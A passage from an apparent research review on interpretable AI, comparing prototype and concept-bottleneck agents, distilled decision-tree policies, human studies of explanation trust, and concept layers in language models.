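All these wrappers depend on an encoder that a black-box agent has already trained. That agent explored the task, learned which actions led to reward, and learned to represent each state so that a single linear layer could choose the action. The wrapper replaces only that layer. Its small loss of reward shows that prototypes can be used to choose actions once a good encoder exists. It does not show how much an agent would lose if it had to learn the task while choosing every action through prototypes. Such an agent would have to learn its encoder, prototypes and behaviour together, and bad prototypes early on could keep it from reaching the states it needed to learn from.

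Designers must also train a black-box agent before they can build the wrapper. Borzillo and colleagues acknowledge this dependence as a limitation and propose learning directly from the task instead.

ProtoSAC, the agent in *This State Looks Like That*, acts through prototypes. It modifies soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for tasks with continuous actions, such as setting a motor's power. SAC trains an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow them. It also rewards the actor for varying its actions, so that the agent keeps exploring. ProtoSAC replaces the ordinary actor with a set of learned prototypes. Each prototype represents a cluster of similar states and has its own bell curve of actions, centred on the action that usually suits those states.

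The agent combines these curves, weighting each by how closely the current state resembles its prototype. Suppose a lunar module is 75% similar to a prototype for falling fast, whose average thrust is 0.8, and 25% similar to one for descending gently, whose average thrust is 0.2. Its average thrust is then 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. The critic only guides training, so an opaque critic does not add a hidden step to the trained agent's decisions.

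The paper reports that ProtoSAC matches ordinary SAC on eight continuous-control tasks, from balancing a pendulum to landing a lunar module. This is better evidence than any of the wrapper results that an agent can learn through prototypes without losing reward, because ProtoSAC doesn't get its behaviour from an already trained black box. But it may still need more compute to reach the same reward. A project report from HKHLR, the high-performance computing centre of the German state of Hesse, describes earlier work on policies built from clusters of states. It concludes that interpretable policies often require a more complicated algorithm and more computing power.

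ProtoSAC's tasks also need a much less capable encoder than driving from pixels does. The state is usually three numbers in the pendulum task and eight in the lunar lander task. An agent that had to learn prototypes from pixels would face a harder problem, and its results could be closer to the failures of jointly learned prototypes on Car Racing.

### Untested explanations

*This State Looks Like That* describes ProtoSAC's explanations as faithful. They are faithful to the final calculation, but a person may still misunderstand what a prototype represents. For a pendulum, a person can check by comparing the current angle and speed with the prototype's, provided the agent compares those same numbers and not an encoder's version of them. A person can't check a racing scene this directly.

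Vamshi and Yang say their user study tests both the plausibility and the faithfulness of their examples. Participants rated how well each example represented its action and predicted whether the car would drive safely. Such results can show whether the examples are useful to people, but by Jacovi and Goldberg's standard they cannot show whether the examples are faithful.

Nobody appears to have put a prototype agent through the tests that image prototypes failed. Some of those tests would need changes, because an agent's prototype is usually a whole scene, with no highlighted box whose location could be wrong. Researchers could instead alter parts of the scene that should not matter, such as the colour of the grass, and measure how much the similarity scores change. They could also check whether the scenes that best match the braking example have anything in common besides the braking.

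Baniecki and Biecek's substitution of cars for birds would be easy to adapt. A researcher could replace the braking example with a picture of an empty straight road, retrain the transformation networks and measure the reward. If the car still drove well, its success would not depend on what the example showed. This outcome is plausible because the wrapper's training rewards imitation of the original actions and does not require matching scenes to look alike. Existing results support it only weakly. On Car Racing, human-chosen and automatic examples earned almost the same reward, although participants thought the human-chosen ones represented most of the actions slightly better. Both sets were sensible, so the comparison does not show what would happen with absurd examples.

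These tests would also be more informative on harder tasks. So far, the agents have had at most 17 controls, and the black boxes for the games were small networks already published by others. Vamshi and Yang's method needs at least one example for every action. They note that a language model, which chooses each word or part of a word from a whole vocabulary, would probably need its examples arranged in a hierarchy or clusters, and they regard prototype explanations of open-ended text as largely unsolved.

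## What happens when an agent must act through named concepts?

An agent with a concept bottleneck policy estimates named facts, such as "the pot holds two tomatoes" or "my teammate faces east", then chooses its action from those estimates alone. In small games, such agents often earn as much reward as black-box agents. In most of the experiments, however, the game's software supplied the true concept values, and an agent outside a game has no such source.

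### From observation to concepts to action

Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, trained concept bottleneck policies for several games on a grid, including one in which two cooks make tomato soup. Each cook sees the 5 by 5 cells around it and knows its own position and direction. One part of its network turns this observation into concept estimates, such as where both cooks are, which way they face and what they carry. Another part turns the estimates into a probability for each action. Training minimises

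L = L_RL + λ L_C

This is the loss from joint training of a classifier, with L_RL replacing the penalty for wrong answers. L_RL comes from an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, here proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes an action more likely if it brought more reward than expected. Grupen kept concept errors out of the reward because an agent might otherwise avoid situations whose concepts are hard to estimate.

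With λ at 0.5 or below, these agents earned about as much reward as the same network trained by PPO alone. That network had the same narrow middle layer, so a wider black box might have done better. Reward fell when λ was above 0.75. With λ at 5 or more, reward dropped to zero in every game except the easiest kitchen, because the concept loss outweighed the reward.

Grupen also used named concepts to test whether teammates were cooperating, by overwriting one cook's estimates about the other. In a kitchen where the cooks had to pass items across a counter, reward fell almost to zero. In an open kitchen, where some pairs had learned to work separately, reward fell much less on average. The cooks relied most on which way their teammate was facing. Reward dropped whichever of the four directions Grupen substituted, so the drop is unlikely to be due to an unfamiliar input value.

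*Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) used a similar loss, without λ, to train robots that defend a goal in a game of tag. Their concepts include each attacker's relative position and orientation, whether an attacker is close enough to tag, and the attacking team's strategy. The table gives the percentage of games the defenders won. In the "corrected" column, a program replaced wrong concept estimates at every step.

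| Game | Black box | Concepts only | Concepts only, corrected | With side channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 2 against 2 | 19 | 83 | 84 | 51 |
| Simulation, 3 against 3 | 16 | 74 | 80 | 55 |
| Simulation, 5 against 5 | 31 | 78 | 86 | 32 |
| Real robots, 2 against 2 | 35 | 25 | 95 | 10 |

In simulation, the concept-only agents beat the black box by 47 to 64 points, but this does not mean that readability adds capability. Zabounidis and colleagues designed the concepts for this game, and the concept labels gave the agents guidance that the black box never received. When Koh and colleagues gave an ordinary bird classifier the same labels as their bottleneck models, it outperformed those models. Zabounidis and colleagues did not test a black box that received the concept labels.

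The concept-only agents won 83% of the two-against-two games when their concepts included relative position and orientation, but only 23% without them. The side-channel agents also lacked these two concepts and had to carry the information in unnamed numbers, which they did unreliably.

The concept estimates became much worse on real robots, which move differently from simulated ones. Correcting the estimates raised the win rate from 25% to 95% over 20 games, though no person could make such corrections at every step. Partial corrections had less predictable effects. Correcting only position and orientation gave a win rate of 80%, but correcting everything except the attackers' strategy gave 60%.

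### Labels for an agent that keeps changing

An agent's training data depend on what it does, unlike a classifier's fixed set of photographs. Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024) point out in *LICORICE* that an untrained agent sees only situations near its starting point. If people label only those, the concept network learns nothing about situations a better agent reaches later. Joint training needs correct concept labels for every state the agent visits, which is impractical for people to provide. Many of those labels would also be redundant, since consecutive frames are nearly identical.

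Mistakes also build up over a run, since one wrong concept can lead the agent into situations where its concepts are less reliable. Even if errors were independent, an agent that chose correctly at 98% of steps would get through 100 steps without a mistake in only 13% of runs.

LICORICE alternates between labelling and practice. The agent plays with its current policy, and the method keeps a random sample of the states it visits, which spaces them out in time. Several concept networks then estimate the concepts in each sampled state, and annotators label the states on which the networks disagree most. For a concept with distinct values, the disagreement is

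α = 1 − share of networks that give the most common value

If three of five networks predict that a door is open and two predict that it is closed, α is 0.4. The main concept network trains on the new labels and then stays fixed while PPO trains the part that chooses actions. The improved agent plays again, and the cycle repeats.

Ye and colleagues tried this on five games with image input. They first used error-free labels from the games' software in place of human labels, then labels from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that accepts images. The last column gives the reward with GPT-4o's labels as a share of the target.

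| Game | Labels, joint training | Labels, LICORICE | Reward with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 4 million | 500 | under 25% |
| Unlocking a door | 4 million | 300 | 83% |
| Avoiding obstacles | 1 million | 300 | 88% |
| Boxing | 15 million | 3,000 | under 25% |
| Pong | 10 million | 5,000 | under 25% |

In every game, LICORICE with error-free labels earned about 99% or more of the reward of an agent trained on the true concept values. Repeating the cycle was essential for balancing the pole, where a single round of labelling gave only 53%. Because both agents act through concepts, this comparison shows how well LICORICE works with fewer labels, not how much capability is lost by using concepts. But in Pong and pole-balancing, the comparison agent's reward is the highest possible, so no black-box agent could score higher.

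GPT-4o got 30% of the concepts wrong in the door game, 82% in Boxing and 87% in Pong, where some concepts have hundreds of possible values. Newer models may label more accurately, but no model can read a ball's speed from a single frame.

### Objects, relations and a decision tree

In all these agents, a neural network still turns the concepts into an action. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, made that step readable too. Their Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, or SCoBots, play Atari video games in three stages:

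1. An object extractor lists the objects on the screen with their properties, such as type, size, colour, and current and previous position.
2. Fixed formulas compute relations from these properties, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one.
3. A decision tree chooses the action by comparing these numbers with thresholds.

In a skiing game, for example, the tree steers right when the skier's horizontal distance from the left flag exceeds 15 pixels. Standard reinforcement learning adjusts a policy in small steps, which works better for networks than for trees, so the designers first train a small network to choose actions, then use VIPER to train a tree that imitates it.

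The design calls for an extractor that finds objects in the game's frames, but in the experiments the objects came from OCAtari, software that reads them from the game's memory. To imitate a less reliable extractor, Delfosse and colleagues made it miss objects 5% of the time and added random errors of about 3 pixels to their positions. Agents with a neural network in the last stage still learned comparable policies in every game except Kangaroo.

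The table compares SCoBots with deep agents, which learn directly from the frames. For the guided version of SCoBots, the designers removed objects and relations they considered unnecessary and, in some games, added their own reward.

| Game | Deep agent | SCoBot | Guided SCoBot | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 2,127 | 5,080 | 5,043 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 102 | 107 | 137 | 161 |
| Boxing | 90.3 | 97.1 | 69.0 | 4.3 |
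| Freeway | 33.6 | 32.8 | 32.9 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | -23,004 | -23,004 | -6,530 | -4,336 |
| Tennis | -0.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 | -8.3 |

SCoBots do roughly as well as deep agents or better in every game except Boxing, where the guided agent scored 69.0. Delfosse and colleagues nevertheless conclude that SCoBots do at least as well in every game. The comparison also favours SCoBots, which received nearly exact object positions while the deep agents had to find the objects in the pixels. The deep agents' scores depend heavily on the set-up. On an older version of the games, which does not randomly repeat the agent's previous action, the researchers' own deep agents scored 10,433 in Asterix and 13,297 in Kangaroo. It is also unclear from the paper whether the printed scores belong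 to the final trees or to the small networks they imitate.

### The Pong agent that watched its opponent

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the other misses. The SCoBot's tree showed that the agent placed its paddle based on the height of the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. This worked because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball with a slight delay. Over 100,000 frames, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle were 99.6% correlated.

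To test this reading, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. The scores of both the SCoBot and the deep agents fell to the level of random play. Saliency maps had suggested that the deep agents were playing sensibly, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles. A deep agent might also fail because an image with a missing paddle is unfamiliar, so this test alone does not prove that it had the same habit as the SCoBot. The researchers therefore also used a version in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball, and they take both results as evidence against the saliency maps.

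The researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the agent. The new agent could play with the opponent visible or hidden. Without the shortcut, it scored 17.5 in the ordinary game, compared with 17.2 before. A designer could also train a deep agent with the opponent hidden, but would first have to suspect that the agent relied on the shortcut.

This explanation was faithful in a way that few prototype explanations are, because the tree's inputs came from the game's memory and "the opponent's height" was the opponent's actual height. If a learned extractor had supplied the number, a reader would again have to ask whether it also encoded other information.

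The designers also used readable concepts to write new rewards. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but agents earn more by staying on the bottom floor and punching monkeys. When the designers rewarded moving towards the joey, the guided agent completed the level. In Skiing, they first based the reward on distance to the flags, but the agent stopped between them, so they had to add a reward for speed.

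### How large can a readable policy be?

A tree can be read as a list of rules, one for each path from top to bottom, such as "if the ball is above the paddle, move up". But it needs suitable concepts to test. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations and left only object properties, the trees got worse in six of the nine games, while the neural versions got noticeably worse in one. A network can subtract the paddle's vertical position from the ball's, but each test in an ordinary tree compares one number with a threshold. Without the relation "vertical distance", a Pong tree would have to divide the paddle's range of 156 pixels into bands, about ten if each were as tall as the paddle, and test the ball's vertical position separately in each.

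Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, trained about 40,000 small policies to imitate strong neural agents. They used trees, linear formulas and small neural networks, then rewrote the policies as plain Python programs with every operation spelled out. One of their linear programs drives an underpowered car out of a valley. It computes three scores and takes the action with the highest:

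- push left: 0.969 × position − 30.830 × velocity + 0.575
- do nothing: −0.205 × position + 22.592 × velocity − 0.630
- push right: −0.763 × position + 8.237 × velocity + 0.054

At position -0.5 and velocity 0.02, which means the car is moving right, the scores are -0.53, -0.08 and 0.60, so the program pushes right. At velocity -0.02, they are 0.71, -0.98 and 0.27, so it pushes left. A reader can work out from this that the program pushes the car in the direction it is already moving, so the car swings higher each time.

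Kohler and colleagues measured readability without asking people. They used the time needed to compute one action as a proxy for the effort of following a single decision, and the program's size as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. These can give different pictures of the same tree. A balanced tree with 128 endpoints needs only seven tests for any one decision, but reading the whole tree means reading all 127 tests. By size, a compact neural network can therefore be more readable than a large tree.

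No type of policy gave the best balance of reward and readability in every task. A tree did best in Pong, where the state has 20 numbers. A small network did best in Lunar Lander, where VIPER's trees had also failed in Vamshi and Yang's tests. Simplifying a policy did not always lower its reward. In Lunar Lander, some simplification made no difference, and in Pong the most complex of these policies did not solve the game. In Seaquest, where the state has 180 numbers, none of the policies reached the 2,000 points that counted as success, including trees with up to 128 nodes. A larger tree might succeed, but few people could read all of it.

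How a policy learns to imitate also matters, because errors build up. A policy that copied the expert only in states the expert had visited did worse than one that also learned what the expert would do in states the policy itself had reached.

Another advantage of small policies is that software can prove how they will behave. For a lunar lander, a designer might want to check that the policy never pushes the craft towards the ground when it is already close to landing. In Kohler and colleagues' tests on neural networks, the time needed to rule out such an action rose steeply with network size.

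### Concepts without names

People supplied all the concepts so far, but *Prism* (Pravetz, 2026) takes them from an agent that has already learned to play Go on a 7-by-7 board. It records the output of the agent's encoder for many positions and groups similar outputs into 64 clusters, which Pravetz calls concepts and labels C0 to C63. A new policy then chooses each move using only the label of the current position's cluster.

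Against GnuGo, a standard Go program, the agent won 99.1% of games with the bottleneck and 98.5% without it. This test was too easy to reveal a loss of skill. Another agent's encoder put every position it met into a single cluster, so its policy had no information about the board, and it still won 98%. In the Atari game Breakout, the same method reduced the reward per life from 15.1 to 0.3, the level of random play. According to Pravetz, this happened because the right move in Breakout depends on where the ball is heading, and the clusters group frames that look alike even if the ball is moving in opposite directions.

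To test whether the concepts cause the agent's moves, Pravetz took 500 Go positions and replaced the concept in each with five others in turn. The move changed in 69.4% of these 2,500 cases. Since the policy receives only the concept's number, that number had to determine the move. The result therefore measures how often two concepts lead to different moves and cannot show whether either has a meaning.

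In a second, more informative test, Pravetz made the agent play a random legal move whenever a certain concept was active. For C16, which was active in 15.4% of positions, this cut the win rate from 100% to 51.8%. For C47, the most common concept, which was active in 33.0% of positions, it cut the win rate only to 90.6%. The agent's play in C16 positions is evidently crucial, which the concept's frequency would not have revealed.

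A person still cannot read "C16" as a reason for a move. Someone would have to study the positions in the cluster, guess what they share, and test the guess. The clusters also depend on the random starting point of the sorting. Pravetz compared runs with a measure that is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. The average was 0.214, so another run might have no cluster that matches C16. Pravetz suggests pairing the concepts with plain-language descriptions but leaves this for later work. Until then, the method is better at finding which situations matter than at explaining what the agent does in them.

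### Has anyone measured leakage in an agent?

Grupen tested directly for leaked information in a game where agents clear pollution and gather apples. At every step, Grupen replaced all the agents' concept estimates with the true values. This erases any leaked information, so agents that relied on it would earn less. The reward fell slightly, which Grupen interprets as a sign of a little leakage.

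This test is cruder than the measures for classifiers because it detects only leaks that affect reward and does not identify the hidden information. The drop could also occur without a leak, because the part of the network that chooses actions learned from the estimates and may have adapted to their usual errors.

The LICORICE results allow a different, rough check for leakage, though Ye and colleagues did not present them that way. Their target reward comes from an agent that acts on true concept values, so an agent whose concept estimates carried much useful extra information should be able to beat it. In Boxing, LICORICE only matched the target of 86 points, although 100 were possible. Its training may also discourage leakage, because the concept network learns only from concept labels, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that graded scores can leak even with this kind of training.

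Zabounidis and colleagues tried to keep concept information out of their side channel by making its numbers uncorrelated with the concept scores. This removes only linear relationships. For example, if a concept score is equally often -1, 0 or 1, its square is uncorrelated with it but still shows whether the score is zero. The researchers expect a wider side channel to make an agent less interpretable, but they did not test this fully.

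The shortcut in Pong would not have counted as leakage. The opponent's height was a correctly named concept with a correct value, and that value carries information about the ball. CTL subtracts the information the true concept carries, so the CTL score would have been zero. For Pravetz's clusters, leakage has no clear meaning, because nobody has said what information C16 is supposed to contain.

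CTL also requires a correct answer for every input, and most situations in a game have no labelled best action. Researchers could use a strong black-box agent's choices as labels, but the measurement would then cover only the situations they had sampled, and an agent that kept learning would soon reach others.

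## Do people foresee these models' mistakes better?

People can often work out what a readable model will answer, but in several experiments they accepted more than half of its wrong answers. Predicting a model's answers and spotting its mistakes are separate abilities, and researchers test them with different tasks. In a prediction task, a person uses an explanation to predict the model's answer, and an explanation that makes this easy has high simulatability. In an error-detection task, the person judges whether the model's answer is right.

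Someone who can predict a model's answers can't necessarily tell which ones are wrong. Suppose a model names 80 of 100 sparrows correctly. A person who predicts every answer and believes them all would score 100% on prediction but catch none of the 20 mistakes. They would still be right in 80% of their judgements about whether the model erred, so studies need to report results for right and wrong answers separately.

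### Trust in wrong answers

Confirmation bias is the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes. Someone who assumes that a classifier is probably right will look for resemblances that support its answer. A prototype model such as ProtoPNet makes them easy to find, because it always has a closest match to display, even when it predicts the wrong species.

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) recruited 950 people online for 19 studies of 50 people each. In one task, participants saw a photograph and the explanation for a single prediction, then judged whether the prediction was correct. The researchers hid the species names so participants couldn't rely on knowledge of birds. They compared ProtoPNet and ProtoTree with BagNet, which adds up evidence from small regions of the image, and Grad-CAM, a post-hoc saliency map. The table gives the percentage of bird predictions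 that participants judged correct.

| Explanation | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.4 | 67.2 |

With ProtoPNet, people believed right predictions about 20 points more often than wrong ones. With ProtoTree, the difference was only 3 points.

Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations create trust even in wrong predictions. Participants did often trust wrong predictions, but all of them saw explanations, so the results don't show that explanations increased this trust. A group without explanations would have had nothing to judge, because the species names were hidden. The 53.6% for ProtoPNet is also close enough to half that it could reflect guessing, given how much the participants differed.

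To reduce confirmation bias, Kim and colleagues also showed people four explanations at once, each for a different species, and asked which species was correct. Guessing would give 25%. When the model was right, people chose correctly 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 71.2% with Grad-CAM. When the model was wrong, the figure for Grad-CAM fell to 26.4%. They did not run this task on the prototype models' wrong predictions.

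ProtoTree's poor result probably had more to do with how it matches patches than with its tree structure. Participants answered 86.5% of questions about a simple decision tree correctly, but their ratings of how alike two patches looked had almost no correlation (0.06) with ProtoTree's similarity scores.

Later experiments found similar problems. In *EPIC* (2025), which adds prototype explanations to an already trained classifier, people recognised correct predictions but had trouble spotting wrong ones. *This Looks Like Those* (2023) reports that people with ProtoPNet's explanations scored 51.5%, not significantly better than guessing. Showing several example images for each prototype raised the score to 62.1%, perhaps because it made the feature they share easier to see.

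People nevertheless valued the explanations. Kim and colleagues asked participants how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they preferred it. The average answers were 6.2 points for a low-risk use such as identifying birds and 10.9 points for a high-risk one such as driving. These margins are larger than most of the accuracy losses measured on birds and cars. But these participants had just struggled to use the explanations, and they rated their own understanding lower after seeing their scores.

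### Predicting the model's answer

It can be much easier for people to predict a model's output than to detect its errors. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, showed online workers a model's ten highest-scoring prototypes for a picture and asked which class the model had chosen. The workers were right 96% of the time for ProtoPNet, 85 to 93% for three of its variants, and 49% for ProtoPool, whose prototypes can each belong to several classes.

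In a separate test, workers judged only 40% of ProtoPNet's matches to be alike, and 43% of the best model's. They could predict the answers without seeing the resemblances because the display showed each prototype's class number and relative score. If seven of the ten prototypes belonged to class 12, a worker could answer "12" without looking at a picture.

Davoodi and colleagues also left out pictures for which the top ten prototypes alone would have changed the model's answer. This makes the test fair to the workers but removes the cases where a short explanation is most misleading. For ProtoPool on birds, the top ten prototypes alone reproduced only 12% of the full model's answers.

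*Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022) found a similar gap with 15 participants, who identified the class from ProtoPNet's prototypes 98% of the time but considered only 27% of the prototypes fully useful for doing so. For ProtoTree, the figures were 55% and 20%.

Tomczyk and colleagues built IsoPartFormer, a classifier that encodes each part of a bird separately, and compared it with three other methods in a pilot with 33 people. Each person answered three questions per method in each of two tasks, which gave 99 answers per method and task. In one task they chose the true species from four explanations, and in the other they judged whether a single prediction was right. The last column of the table averages the percentage of right predictions they accepted and the percentage of wrong ones they rejected, so guessing would give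 50%.

| Explanation | Chose true species | Chose model's answer | Judged predictions correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| IsoPartFormer | 43.4 | 51.5 | 53.4 |
| ProtoViT | 39.4 | 46.5 | 54.7 |
| PDiscoFormer | 25.3 | 33.3 | 50.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 40.4 | 38.4 | 64.6 |

In the middle column, which is the pilot's measure of simulatability, IsoPartFormer leads ProtoViT by five answers out of 99. Even if every answer were independent, a study would need about 1,560 answers per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small.

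The measure is also questionable, because the researchers asked participants for the true species but counted a choice as a successful prediction of the model's answer whenever the two matched. The published percentages imply that when the model was wrong, people chose its wrong answer in 23 of 50 cases with IsoPartFormer and 14 of 50 with Grad-CAM. Part of IsoPartFormer's higher simulatability may therefore come from explanations that led people to make the same mistakes as the model. Grad-CAM helped people most in judging whether a prediction was right.

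### Foreseeing an agent's failures

People who use an agent need to judge when to rely on it. Their trust is well calibrated if it is high when the agent will succeed and low when it will fail. Kenny and colleagues report that people had better-calibrated trust and better task performance with their prototype wrapper than with standard explanations or a black box.

Vamshi and Yang tested their version, which selects its prototypes automatically, on two groups of 25 people. One group saw the prototypes for the racing agent's actions. The other read that the car had learned from millions of simulations and that no explanation was available. Both groups rated from 1 to 5 whether the car would drive safely in each of 20 scenes. The car drove safely in all ten scenes from the ordinary game and failed in all ten that contained new types of road or red obstacles.

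The groups rated the ordinary scenes similarly, but the group with prototypes rated the failures as less safe. Vamshi and Yang plot these ratings without a significance test and conclude that prototypes help people anticipate failures.

However, the car failed in every unfamiliar scene and was safe in every familiar one, so a person could do well just by distrusting anything unusual. The prototypes may have helped by showing what ordinary scenes look like, rather than how the agent chooses its actions. Four random pictures from the ordinary game might have worked just as well. Mentioning millions of simulations may also have increased the other group's trust. A better test would include unfamiliar scenes that the car handles safely and familiar ones in which it crashes.

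### Correcting concepts by hand

The largest experiment tested concept bottlenecks. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, had 363 people tell legitimate emails from fraudulent ones and 342 people tell two species of sparrow apart. Each person classified ten items with one of four levels of help. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right on eight. The table gives the percentage of items people classified correctly.

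| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 |
| Its answer | 81 | 79 |
| Its answer and six concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Its answer and six concepts that people could change | 83 | 83 |

One group saw the same model's answers without the concepts, so the comparison shows what the concepts add. Overall, the concepts added 2 to 4 points, which was not statistically significant. But on emails that the model got wrong, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer. This is the best evidence so far that a readable layer helps people catch mistakes, although the difference only just reached significance (p = 0.047). On sparrows that the model got wrong, there was no significant difference.

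Over a third of the people who could change concepts never did, but the others mostly used the feature sensibly. With sparrows, people changed 33% of the wrong concept values and 5% of the right ones. They classified 88% of the birds correctly when they made a change and 79% when they did not. With emails, where concepts such as "operational tone" are harder to judge than a striped chest, they changed 22% of the wrong values and 9% of the right ones, and their accuracy did not improve.

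Excluding people who never made a change raises the sparrow group's accuracy to 86%, significantly above the 79% for people who saw only the answer. This comparison favours the concepts because it removes the less engaged people from only one group. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion made no difference for emails, so engagement is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) let twelve people with dermatology expertise correct a model's concept scores while diagnosing ten skin photographs each. The model was right on seven of the ten photographs. Seven of the experts made a total of 93 changes to the scores, but only 14 of these changed the model's diagnosis. The changes generally made the concepts more accurate but not the diagnoses.

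In the same paper, 104 people played Blackjack with advice from a model. People who also saw the concepts, such as the total value of the player's cards, chose better moves than those who saw only the advice (p = 0.042). Making corrections increased people's agreement with the model but did not significantly improve their play. Each group had only 13 people.

These results are much less favourable than those from Koh and colleagues' simulated corrections. Unlike in a simulation, people choose which scores to change and may disagree with the dataset's labels. Furby and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the concepts people identified varied widely and led to worse answers than the model's own.

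An accurate correction can make the model's prediction worse when the concept labels are wrong. The bird dataset assigns concepts by species, so a sparrow photographed from behind can have the label "striped chest" even though no stripes are visible. A careful person would set that concept to "absent", but the output layer learned that this species has a striped chest, so the correction would push it towards the wrong species. Bogani and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing photographs in which all six concepts were visible and checking the labels by hand. Corrections would probably help less on ordinary photographs.

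Corrections may also affect how much people trust a model. Furby and colleagues found that experts agreed with the model on 82% of the photographs where they made no corrections, although it was right on only 70% overall. Where they did make corrections, they had agreed with its first answer 66% of the time. The researchers argue that making corrections helps people calibrate their trust. But distrust could also lead to corrections, since people are more likely to examine the concepts when they already doubt the answer.

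### Separating helpful explanations from faithful ones

An explanation can help people without describing how the model works. In Tomczyk and colleagues' pilot, people chose the model's answer almost as often with ProtoViT as with IsoPartFormer. Yet the importance ProtoViT assigns to each part correlates only weakly (0.11) with the effect of removing that part, far below IsoPartFormer's correlation. The people using ProtoViT must have relied on something else, perhaps how similar the pictures looked overall.

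A study could separate the two by using one model and varying only the explanation. One group would see the model's answer alone, another its real explanation, and a third an equally convincing decoy. For a prototype classifier, the decoy could keep the real scores but replace each matched patch with another part of the same species. If the decoy helped as much as the real explanation, the benefit would not come from the reasons displayed. Neither Bogani and colleagues nor Vamshi and Yang included a decoy group.

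The study would also need questions on which a false explanation leads to wrong predictions. For example, participants would see the explanation from the hypothetical classifier that relies on the feeder but whose explanation is the sparrow's striped crown. They would then predict the classifier's answer for two edited photographs, one without the feeder and one with a plain crown. Those who believed the explanation would expect the answer to change only for the photograph with the plain crown, and they would be wrong about both. A faithful explanation could help them predict both answers correctly.

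Such a study would need far more people than most of these experiments had, and tasks closer to real use. Apart from Bogani and colleagues' groups of roughly 90, few had more than 50 people, and most participants were not experts. A doctor or a safety driver would have more knowledge to check an explanation against, but less time to read it.

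## What does readability cost a language model?

The studies so far used classifiers and small game agents, but the most capable agents now run on language models. Four concepts can cover everything a racing car does, but no short list can cover the work of a language model, which may have to fix a Python program, summarise a court ruling or answer a customer. Researchers have tried three ways around this: adding a much larger concept layer, removing most of the network's internal connections, and changing how its neurons respond so that more of them have a single meaning.

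### Loss and compute

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, it learns to predict tokens in a large collection of text. The pretraining loss is the average of −log P, where P is the probability the model gives to the correct token, so a lower loss means better predictions.

Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so offsetting even a small rise in loss can take a lot of compute. The curve for ordinary models in Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* implies that doubling the compute lowers the loss by only about 4%. A readable layer that raised the loss by 4% would waste about half the compute, and one that raised it by 10% would waste about four-fifths. Extra compute is therefore the most useful measure of readability's effect here.

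### A concept layer for text

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) starts with sorting texts into classes, such as positive and negative restaurant reviews. As in the label-free image models, ChatGPT listed concepts for each class, a separate network scored how well each concept fitted each text, and a concept layer learned to reproduce the scores. Sun and colleagues also "corrected" the scores before training by setting a concept's score to zero whenever the concept belonged to a different class from the text.

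The table shows the percentage of texts classified correctly. The black box is RoBERTa, the small language model that the concept models also start from.

| Texts | Black box | Concepts, uncorrected | Concepts, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 94.6 | 90.1 | 94.1 |
| Yelp reviews | 97.8 | 93.1 | 98.1 |
| News | 95.1 | 90.1 | 94.5 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 99.2 | 98.3 | 99.3 |

The correction removes almost the whole gap, but it does so by putting the answer into the concept labels. Suppose a positive review praises the lobster and complains about the price. The correction sets "overpriced" to zero because it is a concept for negative reviews. The model therefore learns that this review does not call the food overpriced, and the score has to mean something like "overpriced, in a review that is negative overall". The uncorrected models lose between 0.9 and 5.0 points, which is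 probably a better estimate of the loss from using concept scores that match their names.

Sun and colleagues tested what they call faithfulness by asking online workers whether each concept fitted the texts that activated it most. Their model averaged 4.12 out of 5, compared with 2.75 for an earlier method. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, such ratings measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. In a more relevant test, deleting the "overpriced" concept changed 2,726 Yelp predictions from negative to positive. Another language model classified 79% of those reviews as complaining about prices. The concept clearly affects the predictions, mostly for the stated reason, though in some of the other 21% its score may have reflected general displeasure.

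### Writing with mostly unnamed numbers

Generating text is harder, because the model has to choose among tens of thousands of tokens at every step. Sun and colleagues gave Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), a few named concepts and a side channel of unnamed numbers. For news, the named concepts were "world", "sport", "business" and "technology". These concepts can influence the topic, but the side channel has to supply nearly everything else, including grammar and facts.

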